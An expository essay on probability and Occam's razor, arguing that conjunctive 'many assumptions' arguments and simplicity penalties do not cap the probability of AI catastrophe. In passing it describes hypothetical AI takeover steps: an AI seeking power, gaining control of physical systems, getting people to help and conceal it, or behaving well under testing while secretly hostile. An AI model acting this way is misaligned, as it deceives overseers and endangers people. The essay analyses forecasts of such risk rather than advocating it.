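# Conjunctive hypotheses and Occam's razor: why simplicity penalties do not bound the probability of catastrophic outcomes

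## The argument from many assumptions and the probability it uses

Occam's razor is the principle that, among explanations that fit the same observations, the one with the fewest assumptions is preferable. Scientists and philosophers use it to choose between theories, and people also apply it to forecasts. When someone predicts a catastrophe, such as human extinction through artificial intelligence, a critic may answer that the prediction needs many things to be true at once, that each added assumption makes it less likely, and that the catastrophe must therefore be improbable. The razor is connected to such forecasts by the rule that two claims together are never more probable than one of them alone. Ruby's LessWrong wiki entry *Occam's Razor* derives the principle from this rule, though the razor has several versions and the derivation suits some better than others.

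### The argument in premises

Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. The catastrophe happens only if A, B, C and several further things are all true.
2. Each of these things is uncertain.
3. A claim that several things are all true is less probable than its parts.
4. So the catastrophe is improbable.
5. So it deserves little concern.

The engineer Alan Winfield gave a short version of the argument in *Artificial intelligence will not turn into a Frankenstein's monster* (2014). For AI to cause a disaster, people would have to build an AI equal to a human, and the AI would have to understand its own workings, improve itself into a superintelligence and start consuming resources. People would then have to fail to switch it off. Winfield concluded that the risk, "while not impossible, is improbable." Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, quoted this passage in his Scientific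 American article *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (2017). He added that all such scenarios involve "a long sequence of if-then contingencies", any one of which could fail and prevent the disaster.

The economist Robin Hanson argued along similar lines in *AI Risk Again*, published on Overcoming Bias in March 2023. He was criticising the idea that one small AI project might suddenly outgrow the rest of the world economy. He argued that the project would have to keep its key innovation from its rivals, and that its system would have to be far smarter than others in most important areas, manage its own enormous internal coordination, and have its own plans and goals. For this to cause extinction, the system's behaviour would also have to turn against its owners' aims without testing or monitoring stopping it. Hanson granted that all this is logically possible but thought others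 gave it too high a probability. A commenter defending his position under *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to Hanson, complained of "piling on several a priori unlikely assumptions".

Few critics put numbers on the steps, but the psychologist Gary Marcus did in his 2025 review, *The “AI 2027” Scenario*. He was reviewing *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the near future in which a fictional company builds increasingly capable AI systems. In the darker of its two endings, the last system wipes out humanity. Marcus supposed that the story needs eight conditions, gave each a 5% chance, which he thought generous, and treated them as independent for simplicity. The product is 0.05⁸, or about 3.9 × 10⁻¹¹ (roughly one in 26 billion), and he called the chance of the ending "indistinguishable from zero".

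A person can accept the low probability this arithmetic gives and still think advanced AI deserves concern. Marcus, for example, wrote that the world is unprepared for advanced AI and should get moving. Hanania, in *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*, arrives at a 4% chance that AI wipes people out and that they can do something about it, and thinks this is high enough that some people should work on the problem. *The Basic Case for Doom*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, multiplies four premises at 50%, 60%, 30% and 70%, gets about 6%, and offers the result as a case for worry.

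### Conjunctions, conditions and chains

An everyday example shows the probability the argument uses. A commuter takes a bus to the station and then a train to work. Let A be the claim that her bus is late, and B the claim that she misses her train. She knows that the bus is late one day in five. When it is late, she misses the train seven times in ten, and when it is on time, she misses it one time in twenty.

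The probability of 0.2 for a late bus is a prior, the probability someone gives to a claim before taking account of some piece of evidence. The 0.7 is a conditional probability, the probability of B assuming A is true, written P(B|A). "The bus is late and she misses the train" is a conjunction, a claim that several things are all true, and its probability is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. She can also miss the train after a punctual bus, with probability 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, so P(B) is 0.14 + 0.04 = 0.18. "The bus is late or she misses the train" is a disjunction, a claim that at least one of several things is true. Its probability is the 0.2 for a late bus plus the 0.04 for missing the train after a punctual one, or 0.24.

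Now suppose a colleague hears that she missed her train. The colleague should raise the probability that the bus was late from 0.2 to 0.14 / 0.18, or about 0.78. This is the posterior, the probability of a claim given the evidence.

Two claims are independent when the truth of one leaves the probability of the other unchanged. A late bus and a missed train are far from independent, since a late bus raises the chance of missing the train from 0.18 to 0.7. Multiplying 0.2 by 0.18 therefore gives 0.036 for the conjunction, about a quarter of the correct value.

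The conjunction rule is the inequality behind the third premise:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A), and P(A and B) ≤ P(B).

The conjunction rule, P(A and B) ≤ P(A), holds because every case in which both A and B happen is also a case in which A happens. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) call it perhaps the simplest and most basic qualitative law of probability, and note that it doesn't require A and B to be independent. The matching rule for disjunctions is P(A or B) ≥ P(A).

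The conjunction rule ranks claims and does not give the size of any of them. For that one needs the chain rule. By definition P(B|A) is P(A and B) divided by P(A), so P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A). Treating "A and B" as a single claim and adding a third gives

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B).

C is the claim that the commuter misses her morning meeting. If she misses it nine times in ten when she has missed her train, the probability of the whole sequence is 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.126. A chain estimate is a figure calculated this way, by listing the steps to an outcome and multiplying a probability for each.

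Chain estimates fall quickly as the list grows, even when each step looks likely:

| Probability of each step | 4 steps | 6 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 66% | 53% | 35% |
| 0.8 | 41% | 26% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 6.3% | 1.6% | 0.1% |

Multiplying the probabilities of ten steps that are each 80% likely gives about 11%. Six steps that are each 50% likely give 1.6%. For ten steps to have an even chance of all being true, each must be about 93% likely, which is more confidence than most people would claim about any single question on a new technology.

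### What the argument gets right

If an outcome cannot happen without A, B and C, it is no more likely than the least likely of the three. Someone who thinks the outcome likely must therefore think each of the three likely, and needs a reason for each. For example, an analysis in Scientific American of how an AI might cause human extinction lists four requirements: the AI would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and keep operating without people to support it. Someone convinced only that the AI would gain control of those systems has no grounds yet for believing it would meet the other three requirements.

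The rule does not establish that the conjunction is improbable, however. If three steps each have a probability of 0.99 given the earlier ones, the conjunction has a probability of about 97%. To show that a conjunction is improbable, and not just less probable than its parts, a critic has to supply the conditional probabilities that the chain rule uses.

The number of premises in an argument is also a poor count of the steps. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions about AI in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast. The median conclusion rested on five premises. Pessimistic conclusions rested on 5.85 on average and optimistic ones on 5.47. This difference is real but small, so a penalty for length would count against optimistic conclusions almost as much as pessimistic ones. Some premises also offer alternative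 support for the same conclusion. One optimistic argument in the study, by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, has three parallel lines of reasoning, and its conclusion would still have support if one of them failed.

### How people judge detailed stories

There is good evidence that people neglect the conjunction rule when a story is vivid. In their best-known experiment, Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, a 31-year-old who is single, outspoken and very bright, and who studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second cannot be more probable, because it requires the first to be true, yet 85% chose it. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that the students judged by representativeness,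 or how well each description matched Linda, and a feminist bank teller matches her better than a bank teller.

Tversky and Kahneman tested whether the students had read "bank teller" as "bank teller and not a feminist" by changing the wording to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". In a new group of 75, 57% still rated the conjunction higher. Statistical training helped in this direct comparison. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error on a rating scale. Expertise in the subject matter did not help. When 103 physicians ranked the symptoms that a patient might have, they put a conjunction of a typical and an untypical symptom above the untypical symptom alone in 91% of cases on average.

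The experiments on forecasting come closest to the argument about catastrophe. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension. In a similar test with 245 students, the estimates were 2.2% for a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people and 3.1% for an earthquake in California that caused such a flood. *Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay on these results, points out that each group of forecasters saw only one statement, so nobody could have read the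 shorter one as "suspension but no invasion".

These figures do not measure how often people make the error in daily life, because Tversky and Kahneman, by their own account, designed their problems to bring it out. The error is also less common when the question is about countable cases. When a health survey question asked for percentages, 65% of respondents gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. When the question asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, 25% made the error. In a group who first estimated how many of the men were over 55, 11% made it.

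Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and the dangers of AI, used the findings to criticize detailed predictions in *Burdensome Details*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. He advises readers to treat every "and" in a forecast as lowering its probability and to ask how anyone could know each detail. If a futurist describes a slide into nanotechnological war that begins when China refuses to abide by an arms-control agreement, Yudkowsky asks why the country is China. He also suggests counting improbability in bits, where each bit halves the probability. A claim at one chance in two has 1 bit, a claim at one in sixteen has 4, and the two together have 5, or one chance in thirty-two. He says people go wrong by averaging the plausibility of the parts when they should add the bits. The sum is right only if the bits for each further claim are calculated assuming the earlier claims are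 true, as in the chain rule. Yudkowsky has also named the opposite error, the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone reaches a misleadingly low probability by listing many stages and multiplying their probabilities.

### The story and the outcome

Yudkowsky's essay contains a second piece of advice that matters more here. He suggests that the forecasters in Istanbul might have done better if they had thought about possible reasons for a break in relations, because the shorter statement covers a suspension "for any reason", including an invasion of Poland. The two average estimates cannot both be right, but the conjunction rule does not show which is wrong. The analysts may have rated the invasion story too high, or the suspension alone too low because no cause came to mind. Tversky and Kahneman allow for both errors, and they warn that judging by scenarios favours an outcome with one sequence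 of likely steps over an equally probable outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways.

An outcome here is something that may happen, such as human extinction, however it comes about. A detailed story describes one route to it. The commuter's chain of late bus, missed train and missed meeting has a probability of 0.126. But she can also miss the meeting when the bus is on time. If she misses the train anyway, she misses the meeting nine times in ten. Even when she catches the train, whether or not the bus was late, she misses the meeting, say, one time in twenty. Adding those cases brings the probability of a missed meeting to about 0.20. More detail about the bus would lower the probability of the chain but leave the probability of a missed meeting unchanged.

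The probability of the *AI 2027* scenario also differs from the probability of the outcome it warns of. Marcus multiplied the probabilities of eight conditions for the scenario to unfold as written, with its dates and its bloodless coup. Even if his product were exactly right, it would be the probability of that scenario, not the probability that AI causes human extinction by some route at some date. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, found in February 2026 that progress on quantitative measures had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. That is much stronger evidence against the scenario as written than against the outcome. In The NESS's *The AI 2027 Scenario* (2026), the neurologist Steven Novella says he thinks the scenario is unlikely and only one of many, but asks whether adding twenty years to it would make anyone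 feel much better.

Whether the argument from many assumptions succeeds in a given case therefore depends on the answers to some further questions, which are best taken in this order:

1. Which version of Occam's razor is the critic applying, and what does it penalise?
2. Does the penalty fall on a hypothesis, meaning a claim about how the world works, or on the outcome itself?
3. Does each step have the probability it would have if the earlier steps had already happened?
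4. By what other routes could the same outcome come about?
5. How uncertain are the numbers, and what if the whole argument is mistaken?
6. How far should evidence move a prior that started low?
7. How do the published estimates of AI catastrophe fare under these checks?
8. How much concern does the remaining probability warrant, given what is at stake?
9. What can simplicity still tell anyone about catastrophe?

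## Which Bayesian version of Occam's razor is being applied

People who appeal to Occam's razor may mean any of several principles, which penalise different things. Most of these are easiest to state in Bayesian terms, treating a probability as a degree of confidence that changes with the evidence. For two rival hypotheses H₁ and H₂ and some evidence E,

P(H₁|E) / P(H₂|E) = [P(E|H₁) / P(E|H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)].

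The last ratio compares the two priors. The ratio before it compares what statisticians call the likelihoods of the hypotheses. The likelihood of H is P(E|H), the probability of the evidence if H is true. A hypothesis can have a high likelihood and still be improbable. The philosopher Elliott Sober (2015), in *The probabilistic turn*, gives the example of a noise in the attic. The noise would be very probable if gremlins were bowling up there, but hearing it does not make it probable that there are gremlins.

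Sober also concludes that a Bayesian can reward simplicity, as Occam's razor recommends, only through the prior or the likelihood. If a simpler hypothesis ends up more probable than a complex rival, at least one of these must be higher for the simpler hypothesis.

### Leaving an assumption out and denying it

The argument from many assumptions relies on the conjunction rule, by which A is always at least as probable as A and B together. Sober calls leaving B out "the razor of silence" and contrasts it with "the razor of denial", which asserts that B is false. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Ockham's razor* gives a historical example of each. John Stuart Mill used the razor of silence when he saw no point in explaining an event by A and B if A is enough. The psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan used the razor of denial, holding that if a lower mental faculty is enough to explain what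 an animal does, one should deny that the animal used a higher one.

Denying a claim can lower a forecast's probability much more than dropping the claim raises it. Let A be the claim that some company builds an AI equal to a human expert, and B the claim that a second company does so within five years. Suppose P(A) = 0.5 and P(B|A) = 0.9. Then "A and B" has a probability of 0.45. Dropping B leaves only A, which has a probability of 0.5, while denying B gives "A and not B", which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. "A and not B" sounds simpler because it involves only one company, but it is one-ninth as probable as "A and B".

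The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* notes that no axiom of probability makes A and not B more probable than A and B. A and not B is more probable only when P(B|A) is below 0.5, and a critic needs evidence about second companies to show that it is.

A critic can also say, more cautiously, that at least one of the two claims will turn out false, which has probability 1 − 0.45 = 0.55 here. The inference is sound, but the 0.55 depends on the values 0.5 and 0.9. If P(A) were 0.95, with the same number of assumptions, the probability would be about 0.15.

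Sober thinks the conjunction rule gives the razor of silence a simple Bayesian rationale. Velasco disagrees in *Ockham's Razors*, his 2018 review of Sober's book. "A" and "A and B" are not rivals, so a person can believe both. Dropping any belief raises the probability that all the remaining ones are true, but nobody takes this as a reason to drop it. If B is true, the silent person just believes one truth fewer. Velasco seems right. Under the conjunction rule, each claim a forecaster adds lowers the probability that the whole forecast is true, but only the evidence for a claim can settle whether to make it.

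Velasco does defend denial in some cases. Scientists who found that the aether and vital forces explained nothing concluded that neither exists, and nobody recommends staying agnostic about them. He also invents creatures called "can't see ums", which fear humans and hide extremely well, and thinks it reasonable to believe there are none. All of these were proposed as special kinds of things, and they explain nothing. But the steps in a forecast, such as the self-improving AI that Winfield lists, are possible events, and the fact that an event explains no past observation isn't evidence against it.

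### The simplicity postulate

In 1921 the mathematicians Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys proposed that simpler laws of nature should have higher priors. Infinitely many laws fit any set of measurements, and scientists need a way to choose among them. Fleig-Goldstein's seminar notes on Sober's book illustrate the proposal with equations of increasing complexity. The simplest type gets a prior of 1/2, the next 1/4, the next 1/8 and so on, so the priors add up to 1.

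According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity*, Jeffreys later suggested writing each law as a differential equation and giving it a prior of 2 to the power of −k, where k is the sum of the equation's order, its degree and the absolute values of its coefficients. The equation for a body at rest, ds/dt = 0, has k = 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 and a prior of 1/8. The equation for a body moving at constant speed, d²s/dt² = 0, has k = 4 and a prior of 1/16. The Solomonoff prior, which weights computer programs by their length, develops the same idea.

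Karl Popper objected in 1959 that the postulate contradicts the laws of probability. A straight line has the equation y = a + bx, and a parabola has y = a + bx + cx². If c may be zero, every line is also a parabola, so "the law is a line" implies "the law is a parabola" and cannot be more probable. Priors of 1/4 for lines and 1/8 for parabolas are therefore incoherent. Circular and elliptical orbits raise the same problem, because a circle is a special case of an ellipse.

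The usual fix is to compare only hypotheses that exclude each other, by requiring that c is not zero in a parabola. Probability theory then allows the line to have the higher prior, but doesn't require it. According to Fleig-Goldstein, Sober finds it implausible that c is more likely to be exactly zero than to have any other value, though Fleig-Goldstein thinks this reply assumes what it should prove. In *David MacKay and Occam's Razor* (2011), an exchange with the physicist David MacKay, the statistician Andrew Gelman similarly objects to calculations that give, say, a 60% probability that a coefficient is exactly zero. He would rather keep the term in the model and shrink its coefficient towards zero.

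Popper's example also shows that "fewest assumptions" has two meanings. A line is a parabola plus one more assumption, that c = 0. The line has fewer parameters (adjustable numbers), so the simplicity postulate favours it, but it also makes a stronger claim, so the conjunction rule counts against it. Reassuring forecasts can also be short but claim a lot. "No AI will ever resist being switched off" is true only if every AI complies on every occasion.

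Nobody can use the postulate to calculate a prior for a forecast about AI. Jeffreys wrote that no one had yet stated it precisely enough to give exact priors to all laws, and that he did not know whether anyone ever would.

### What follows from having infinitely many hypotheses

One argument for giving complex theories lower priors needs almost no assumptions. Huemer (2009), in *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?*, traces it to Jeffreys. Theories have a minimum degree of complexity but no maximum, since someone can always devise a more complex one. The probabilities that the true theory has degree 1, 2, 3 and so on without end must add up to 1, so they must tend towards zero.

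This result is weaker than it looks. At most a hundred of infinitely many rival hypotheses can each have a probability of 1% or more, but they need not be the simplest hundred. Suppose someone gives the first three degrees of complexity the probabilities 0.01, 0.04 and 0.45, and divides the remaining 0.5 among the later degrees as 0.25, 0.125 and so on. The third degree is then 45 times as probable as the first. Huemer suggests that a peak like this would seem arbitrary and that a steady decline is more natural, but he grants that the mathematics allows both. The limit also holds whatever order the hypotheses are in, so it has no special connection with simplicity.

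The argument also does not apply to a choice among a few alternatives. Huemer makes this point about the relation between mind and body, for which he counts four main answers. The same point applies to whether humanity will survive the century, a question with only two answers.

Huemer also explains how each simple theory could be more probable than each complex one even if the world is probably complex. Suppose that 10 simple theories equally share a probability of 0.3 and that 1,000 complex theories equally share the other 0.7. Each simple theory has a probability of 0.03 and each complex theory 0.0007, so each simple theory is about 43 times as probable as each complex one, but the true theory is still more likely to be complex. In the same way, someone can give every detailed account of the future a tiny prior and, without contradiction, expect one of them to be correct.

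### The penalty that comes from the evidence

The best-supported version works through the likelihoods and does not require a prior preference for simplicity. Huemer, who finds it the most promising account, gives an example. A simple model gives each of two possible observations a probability of 1/2. A flexible model allows these two and two more, and gives each of the four a probability of 1/4. If one of the first two occurs, it fits both models but supports the simple one twice as strongly.

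MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, asks what rule produced the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. One hypothesis is that each number is the previous one plus a fixed whole number. A rival is that each number comes from the previous one, x, by a formula of the form cx³ + dx² + e, where c, d and e are fractions. Adding 4 each time fits the sequence, and so does −x³/11 + 9x²/11 + 23/11. The next number is 15 under the adding rule and about −19.9 under the cubic formula.

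MacKay gives the two hypotheses equal priors and calculates the likelihood of each:

- **Adding a fixed number.** The first number and the number added can each be any whole number from −50 to 50, which makes 101 values. Only one pair produces the sequence, so the likelihood is 1/101 × 1/101, or about 0.0001.
- **The cubic formula.** The first number again has 101 possible values. Each fraction has a numerator from −50 to 50 and a denominator from 1 to 50, which makes 5,050 combinations. Four of them give the right c, four the right d and two the right e. The likelihood is 1/101 × 4/5,050 × 4/5,050 × 2/5,050, or about 2.5 × 10⁻¹².

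Adding a fixed number is about forty million times as probable as the cubic formula, because the cubic formula could have produced a vast number of other sequences and so gave very little probability to this one. The odds depend on the ranges MacKay chose. If the number added could be anything from −500 to 500, the odds would fall to about four million to one, which is still overwhelming.

Jefferys and Berger (1992), in *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis*, apply the same reasoning to a real dispute. Mercury's closest point to the sun was moving by about 41.6 seconds of arc per century more than astronomers could explain with Newton's theory. The standard deviation of the measurement was about 2. Einstein's general relativity predicted 42.9, and nobody could adjust that figure. Defenders of Newton could add an unseen planet, a ring of matter or a small change to the law of gravity, and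 tune it to match the observations. Jefferys and Berger represent the predictions of this adjustable theory by a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of about 50. The observed figure has a probability density of 0.16 under Einstein's theory and 0.0056 under the adjustable one, a ratio of 28.6 to 1 in favour of Einstein's.

The conclusion depends little on the seemingly arbitrary width of 50, because no bell curve centred on zero brings the ratio below 27.76. Jefferys and Berger also found that Einstein's theory keeps an advantage of at least 15 to 1 under any curve that is symmetric about zero and falls away on both sides.

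A theory is simple in this sense if it allows few outcomes. Such a theory can be hard to understand, as general relativity is, and may not be reassuring. Jefferys and Berger imagine a friend, known for playing pranks, who tosses a coin to decide who does a chore. The hypothesis that the coin has two heads is simpler than the hypothesis that it is fair, because it allows only one result. If the two hypotheses have equal priors, five heads in a row make the two-headed coin 32 times as probable as the fair one.

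MacKay says the simplicity penalty appears by itself in any properly done Bayesian calculation, and he insists that it is not a bias towards simple models. In his exchange with Gelman, he called people who favour simplicity for some arbitrary reason "deluded and dangerous" and recommended models "the size of a house". He also says that a Bayesian should ideally average the predictions of all the models, weighted by the models' probabilities, rather than pick one model at the end. A complex and improbable model then still contributes to the forecast.

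The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Kelly with a serious objection, that the preference for simplicity enters unnoticed through the equal priors. Suppose a complex model has 100 possible settings, only one of which predicts what happened, and a simple model with no settings predicts it too. If each model has a prior of 0.5, each setting has a prior of 0.005, and the simple model ends up 100 times as probable as the complex one. If instead the simple model and each of the 100 settings have the same prior of 1/101, the simple model and the successful setting end up equally probable. Huemer accepts that one can describe the advantage as a matter of priors or of likelihoods. He prefers to compare whole models because that is what people usually mean by "theories". For instance, a new value for the gravitational constant would not count as a rejection of Newton's theory. This convention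 is reasonable, but the size of the penalty depends on how one groups the possibilities.

The penalty also applies only once there is evidence, since, as Huemer points out, a simple theory gains nothing from observations that nobody has made. No one has yet seen whether highly advanced AI leads to catastrophe, so the penalty cannot apply directly to the forecast. It can apply to hypotheses about how AI systems behave, and critics can fairly use it there. Suppose someone believes that a system is secretly hostile and expects a hostile system to behave well in a test half the time. Suppose a harmless system would behave well 95% of the time. Good behaviour then favours the harmless hypothesis by 0.95 to 0.5, or 1.9 to 1, so the believer cannot count both good and bad behaviour as support for hostility.

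### Doubts about a general justification

Huemer doubts that simplicity has any weight beyond what such calculations give it. If a lamp and a computer go off at the same moment, a power failure is a better explanation than a burnt-out bulb and a crashed computer, because two separate faults could have happened at quite different times. If the owner instead leaves both on, goes away for six months and finds both off when she returns, two faults in that time are more probable than a power failure that happens to be under way as she arrives, even though one cause is still simpler than two. In Huemer's view, simplicity is irrelevant here rather than outweighed, because the only question is which explanation is more probable.

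Sober argues that no single justification of the razor holds everywhere. In a 1994 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says that whether parsimony is legitimate depends on facts about the subject, and that it may matter for unrelated reasons in different subjects. *Ockham's Razors* (Steel 2016), another review of Sober's book, describes two kinds of argument that he accepts, one in which the simpler hypothesis has a higher likelihood and one in which a simpler model predicts new data better. Neither assumes that simpler hypotheses are more probable in general.

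Kelly defends the razor by arguing that preferring simple theories helps inquirers find the truth efficiently, and Steel complains that Sober hardly engages with this argument. If Kelly is right, researchers have a good reason to try simple theories first, but his argument would not supply a probability for any forecast.

People can also disagree about which hypothesis is simpler. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes experiments in which chimpanzees took food in ways that the experimenters could not see. Some researchers conclude that chimpanzees form beliefs about what others see. Sceptics reply that the animals may only have learned to respond to others' behaviour, which requires one fewer ability. Defenders of mind-reading answer that a single ability explains many different experiments, while the sceptics need a new explanation for each. The same dispute can arise in forecasts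 about AI. Supposing that AI systems have a general tendency to seek power adds an assumption, but that tendency would explain several steps in a chain at once.

### What a critic of catastrophe forecasts can use

Winfield's list of steps and Marcus's product of eight probabilities both depend on the conjunction rule. This version of Occam's razor applies most directly to a future event, and it needs no theory of simplicity. But the size of the result comes from the probabilities the critic assigns to the steps.

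A critic who has multiplied the probabilities of the steps cannot then lower the result again because the story is complicated, since the product already accounts for every step. Huemer makes the same point about the lamp and the computer. Once we know which explanation is more probable, it would be arbitrary to raise our confidence in the other one just because it is simpler.

Some critics use "simplest" to mean "most usual". Fleig-Goldstein gives the example of a patient with a cough and a fever, who may have a cold or a galactic flu caught during an alien abduction. People call the cold the simpler explanation, but they favour it because colds are common. Likewise, a critic who says the simplest forecast is that civilisation will carry on as before is making a claim about how often civilisations end. To assess that claim, we have to look at the historical record and ask how closely advanced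 AI resembles anything in it.

The simplicity postulate and the penalty from the evidence are useful for comparing general hypotheses about AI, such as that capable systems tend to seek power or that they reliably do what their developers trained them to do. If a critic shows that the hypothesis behind a forecast is improbable, how much this lowers the probability of catastrophe depends on how probable catastrophe would be under the rival hypotheses.

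## Whether the penalty falls on the hypothesis or on the outcome

A simplicity penalty lowers the prior of a complex hypothesis. The argument from many assumptions is meant to show that an outcome is improbable, but an outcome can happen under many hypotheses. The Solomonoff prior can be used to check whether the penalty also applies to outcomes, because it covers every hypothesis that a computer program can express and gives an exact formula for the probability of an outcome. That formula contains a penalty for each hypothesis but no separate penalty for the outcome.

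### How the Solomonoff prior works

Ray Solomonoff proposed the prior in 1964, and Leonid Levin gave it a rigorous mathematical foundation a few years later. Hutter (2006), in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*, presents it as a combination of Occam's razor with a principle he credits to Epicurus, which is to keep every explanation that fits the data. The calculation has four steps:

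1. Choose a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, and write every program for it in 0s and 1s. No program may be the beginning of a longer one.
2. Treat each program as a hypothesis, h, which gives a probability to every possible sequence of observations.
3. Give h the weight w(h) = 2^(−length of h in bits). This is the chance of producing the program by tossing a fair coin for each bit.
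4. Multiply the weight of each hypothesis by the probability of the outcome E under that hypothesis, and add up the results:

P(E) = Σ w(h) × P(E|h)

The symbol Σ means a sum over all hypotheses. The rule in step 1 keeps the weights from adding up to more than 1. If they add up to less, we divide each by the total, and from here on w(h) means the result. Popper's objection about lines and parabolas does not apply here, because the programs count as mutually exclusive hypotheses.

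Yudkowsky, in an essay also called *Occam's Razor*, explains why each extra bit should halve a program's weight. Suppose a coin lands HTTHHT. This result had probability 1 if someone fixed the coin to land exactly this way, and 1/64 if the coin is fair. But a program that stores the six results needs six more bits, and the penalty of 2⁻⁶, or 1/64, cancels the advantage. Without such a penalty, people would eventually decide that all fair coins are fixed.

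A toy example shows how the sum behaves. Suppose there are only four programs, and E is some catastrophe:

| Program | Weight | Probability of E under it | Contribution to P(E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 1/4 | 0.30 | 0.075 |
| 110 | 1/8 | 0.60 | 0.075 |
| 111 | 1/8 | 0.90 | 0.1125 |

The contributions add up to a probability of about 27%, nearly all of it from the three more complex hypotheses. Someone who forecast from the simplest hypothesis alone would put the probability of catastrophe at 2%. The same mistake can also produce an overestimate. If the simplest hypothesis made the catastrophe 90% likely and the other three each made it 2% likely, the probability would be 46%, about half the forecast from the simplest hypothesis alone.

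Barber, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty*, applied a simplified version of the sum to small visual puzzles. The language model GPT-4 proposed six rules for each puzzle, and the researchers scored each rule on its brevity and on how well it reproduced the examples. They then calculated the probability that a square had a certain colour as the share of the total score held by the rules that predicted that colour. A colour could therefore be the most probable even if the best-scoring rule predicted a different one. Barber and colleagues warn that no scoring method can help if the language model never proposes the right kind of rule. A forecaster who considers only a few hypotheses about AI also risks leaving out the right kind.

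### What one hypothesis shows about an outcome

Every term in the sum is zero or more, so keeping one term and dropping the rest cannot raise the total. For any hypothesis h,

P(E) ≥ w(h) × P(E|h).

Hutter calls this the most important property of such a mixture. Young (2026) derives it in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* by imagining that a universal computer imitates another machine. If the instructions for this take 20 bits, the universal computer assigns any observations at least 2⁻²⁰ times the probability that the imitated machine assigns them.

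The inequality gives a minimum for P(E). If a 10-bit hypothesis makes a catastrophe 50% likely, the probability of the catastrophe is at least 1 in 2,048. If the hypothesis takes 40 bits, the minimum falls to about 1 in 2 trillion. Other hypotheses may contribute much more to P(E), so a critic who takes this second figure as an estimate of P(E) has confused a minimum with a maximum.

The length of a story that ends in E does not put an upper bound on P(E) either. As with the commuter's late bus, adding detail makes the story less probable but does not change P(E).

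A simplicity penalty cannot be applied to the outcome itself either, because an outcome with a long description can still be probable. If "E happens" has a long description, so does "E does not happen", which only adds the word "not". If a long description made an outcome improbable, both would be improbable, but their probabilities must add up to 1.

### One law and a hundred events

A forecast that requires many events can carry a much smaller penalty than multiplying their probabilities would suggest, if one law implies them all. Hutter discusses such a case, whether an event such as the sun rising will happen every time. The table compares three priors for the claim that it happens on all n occasions.

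| Prior | 10 events | 100 events | 1,000 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each event is independent, with probability 0.5 | 0.1% | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 9 × 10⁻³⁰² |
| The events have some fixed chance, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely | 9.1% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Half the prior is on a law that the event always happens, half on the second prior | 54.5% | 50.5% | 50.05% |

Under the second prior, the probability of an unbroken run of n events is 1/(n + 1), which falls towards zero as the run gets longer. Hutter objects that nobody who starts from this prior can become confident that all ravens are black, however many black ravens they see, because the prior gives zero probability to the claim that there are no exceptions. The third prior gives that claim a probability of one half, so the probability of an unbroken run never falls below one half, however long the run is.

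The Solomonoff prior treats laws the same way, giving each a weight that depends on its length. If a 20-bit program implies that the event always happens, an unbroken run has a probability of at least 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. This minimum is the same for a hundred events as for a million, because the prior penalizes only the law, not the events that follow from it.

A general tendency of AI systems to seek power would work the same way in a forecast about AI, since it would explain several steps at once. A critic who applies a separate simplicity penalty to each step counts the same complexity several times. Reassuring forecasts can have the same structure. "Developers always find dangerous faults before they release a system" implies safety on thousands of separate occasions, and it would be equally wrong to penalise it once for each release.

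### A thousand coin tosses

Even when no law fixes the individual events, an outcome can be nearly certain although each way it could happen is extremely improbable. In 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, each exact sequence of heads and tails has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9 × 10⁻³⁰², but the probability of getting between 450 and 550 heads is about 0.9986.

A thousand tosses of the coin will almost certainly give between 450 and 550 heads, because about 10³⁰¹ sequences fall in that range and together they account for almost all of the probability. Any one of those sequences is extremely unlikely, since it needs a thousand particular results, each with a probability of one half. Some critics reason about catastrophe like someone who correctly calculates the probability of one sequence with, say, 507 heads and concludes that a total near 500 is absurdly unlikely.

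The same result holds under the Solomonoff prior. One short program describes a fair coin by giving all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences the same probability, and the simplicity penalty applies once, to that program. In a different version of the prior, each program prints one sequence, so a typical sequence of tosses needs its own program, which is about 1,000 bits longer than the instruction "print what follows". Each of these programs has a tiny weight, but there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them, so their weights add up to the weight of the short instruction alone. Hutter reports that the two versions agree to within a constant factor.

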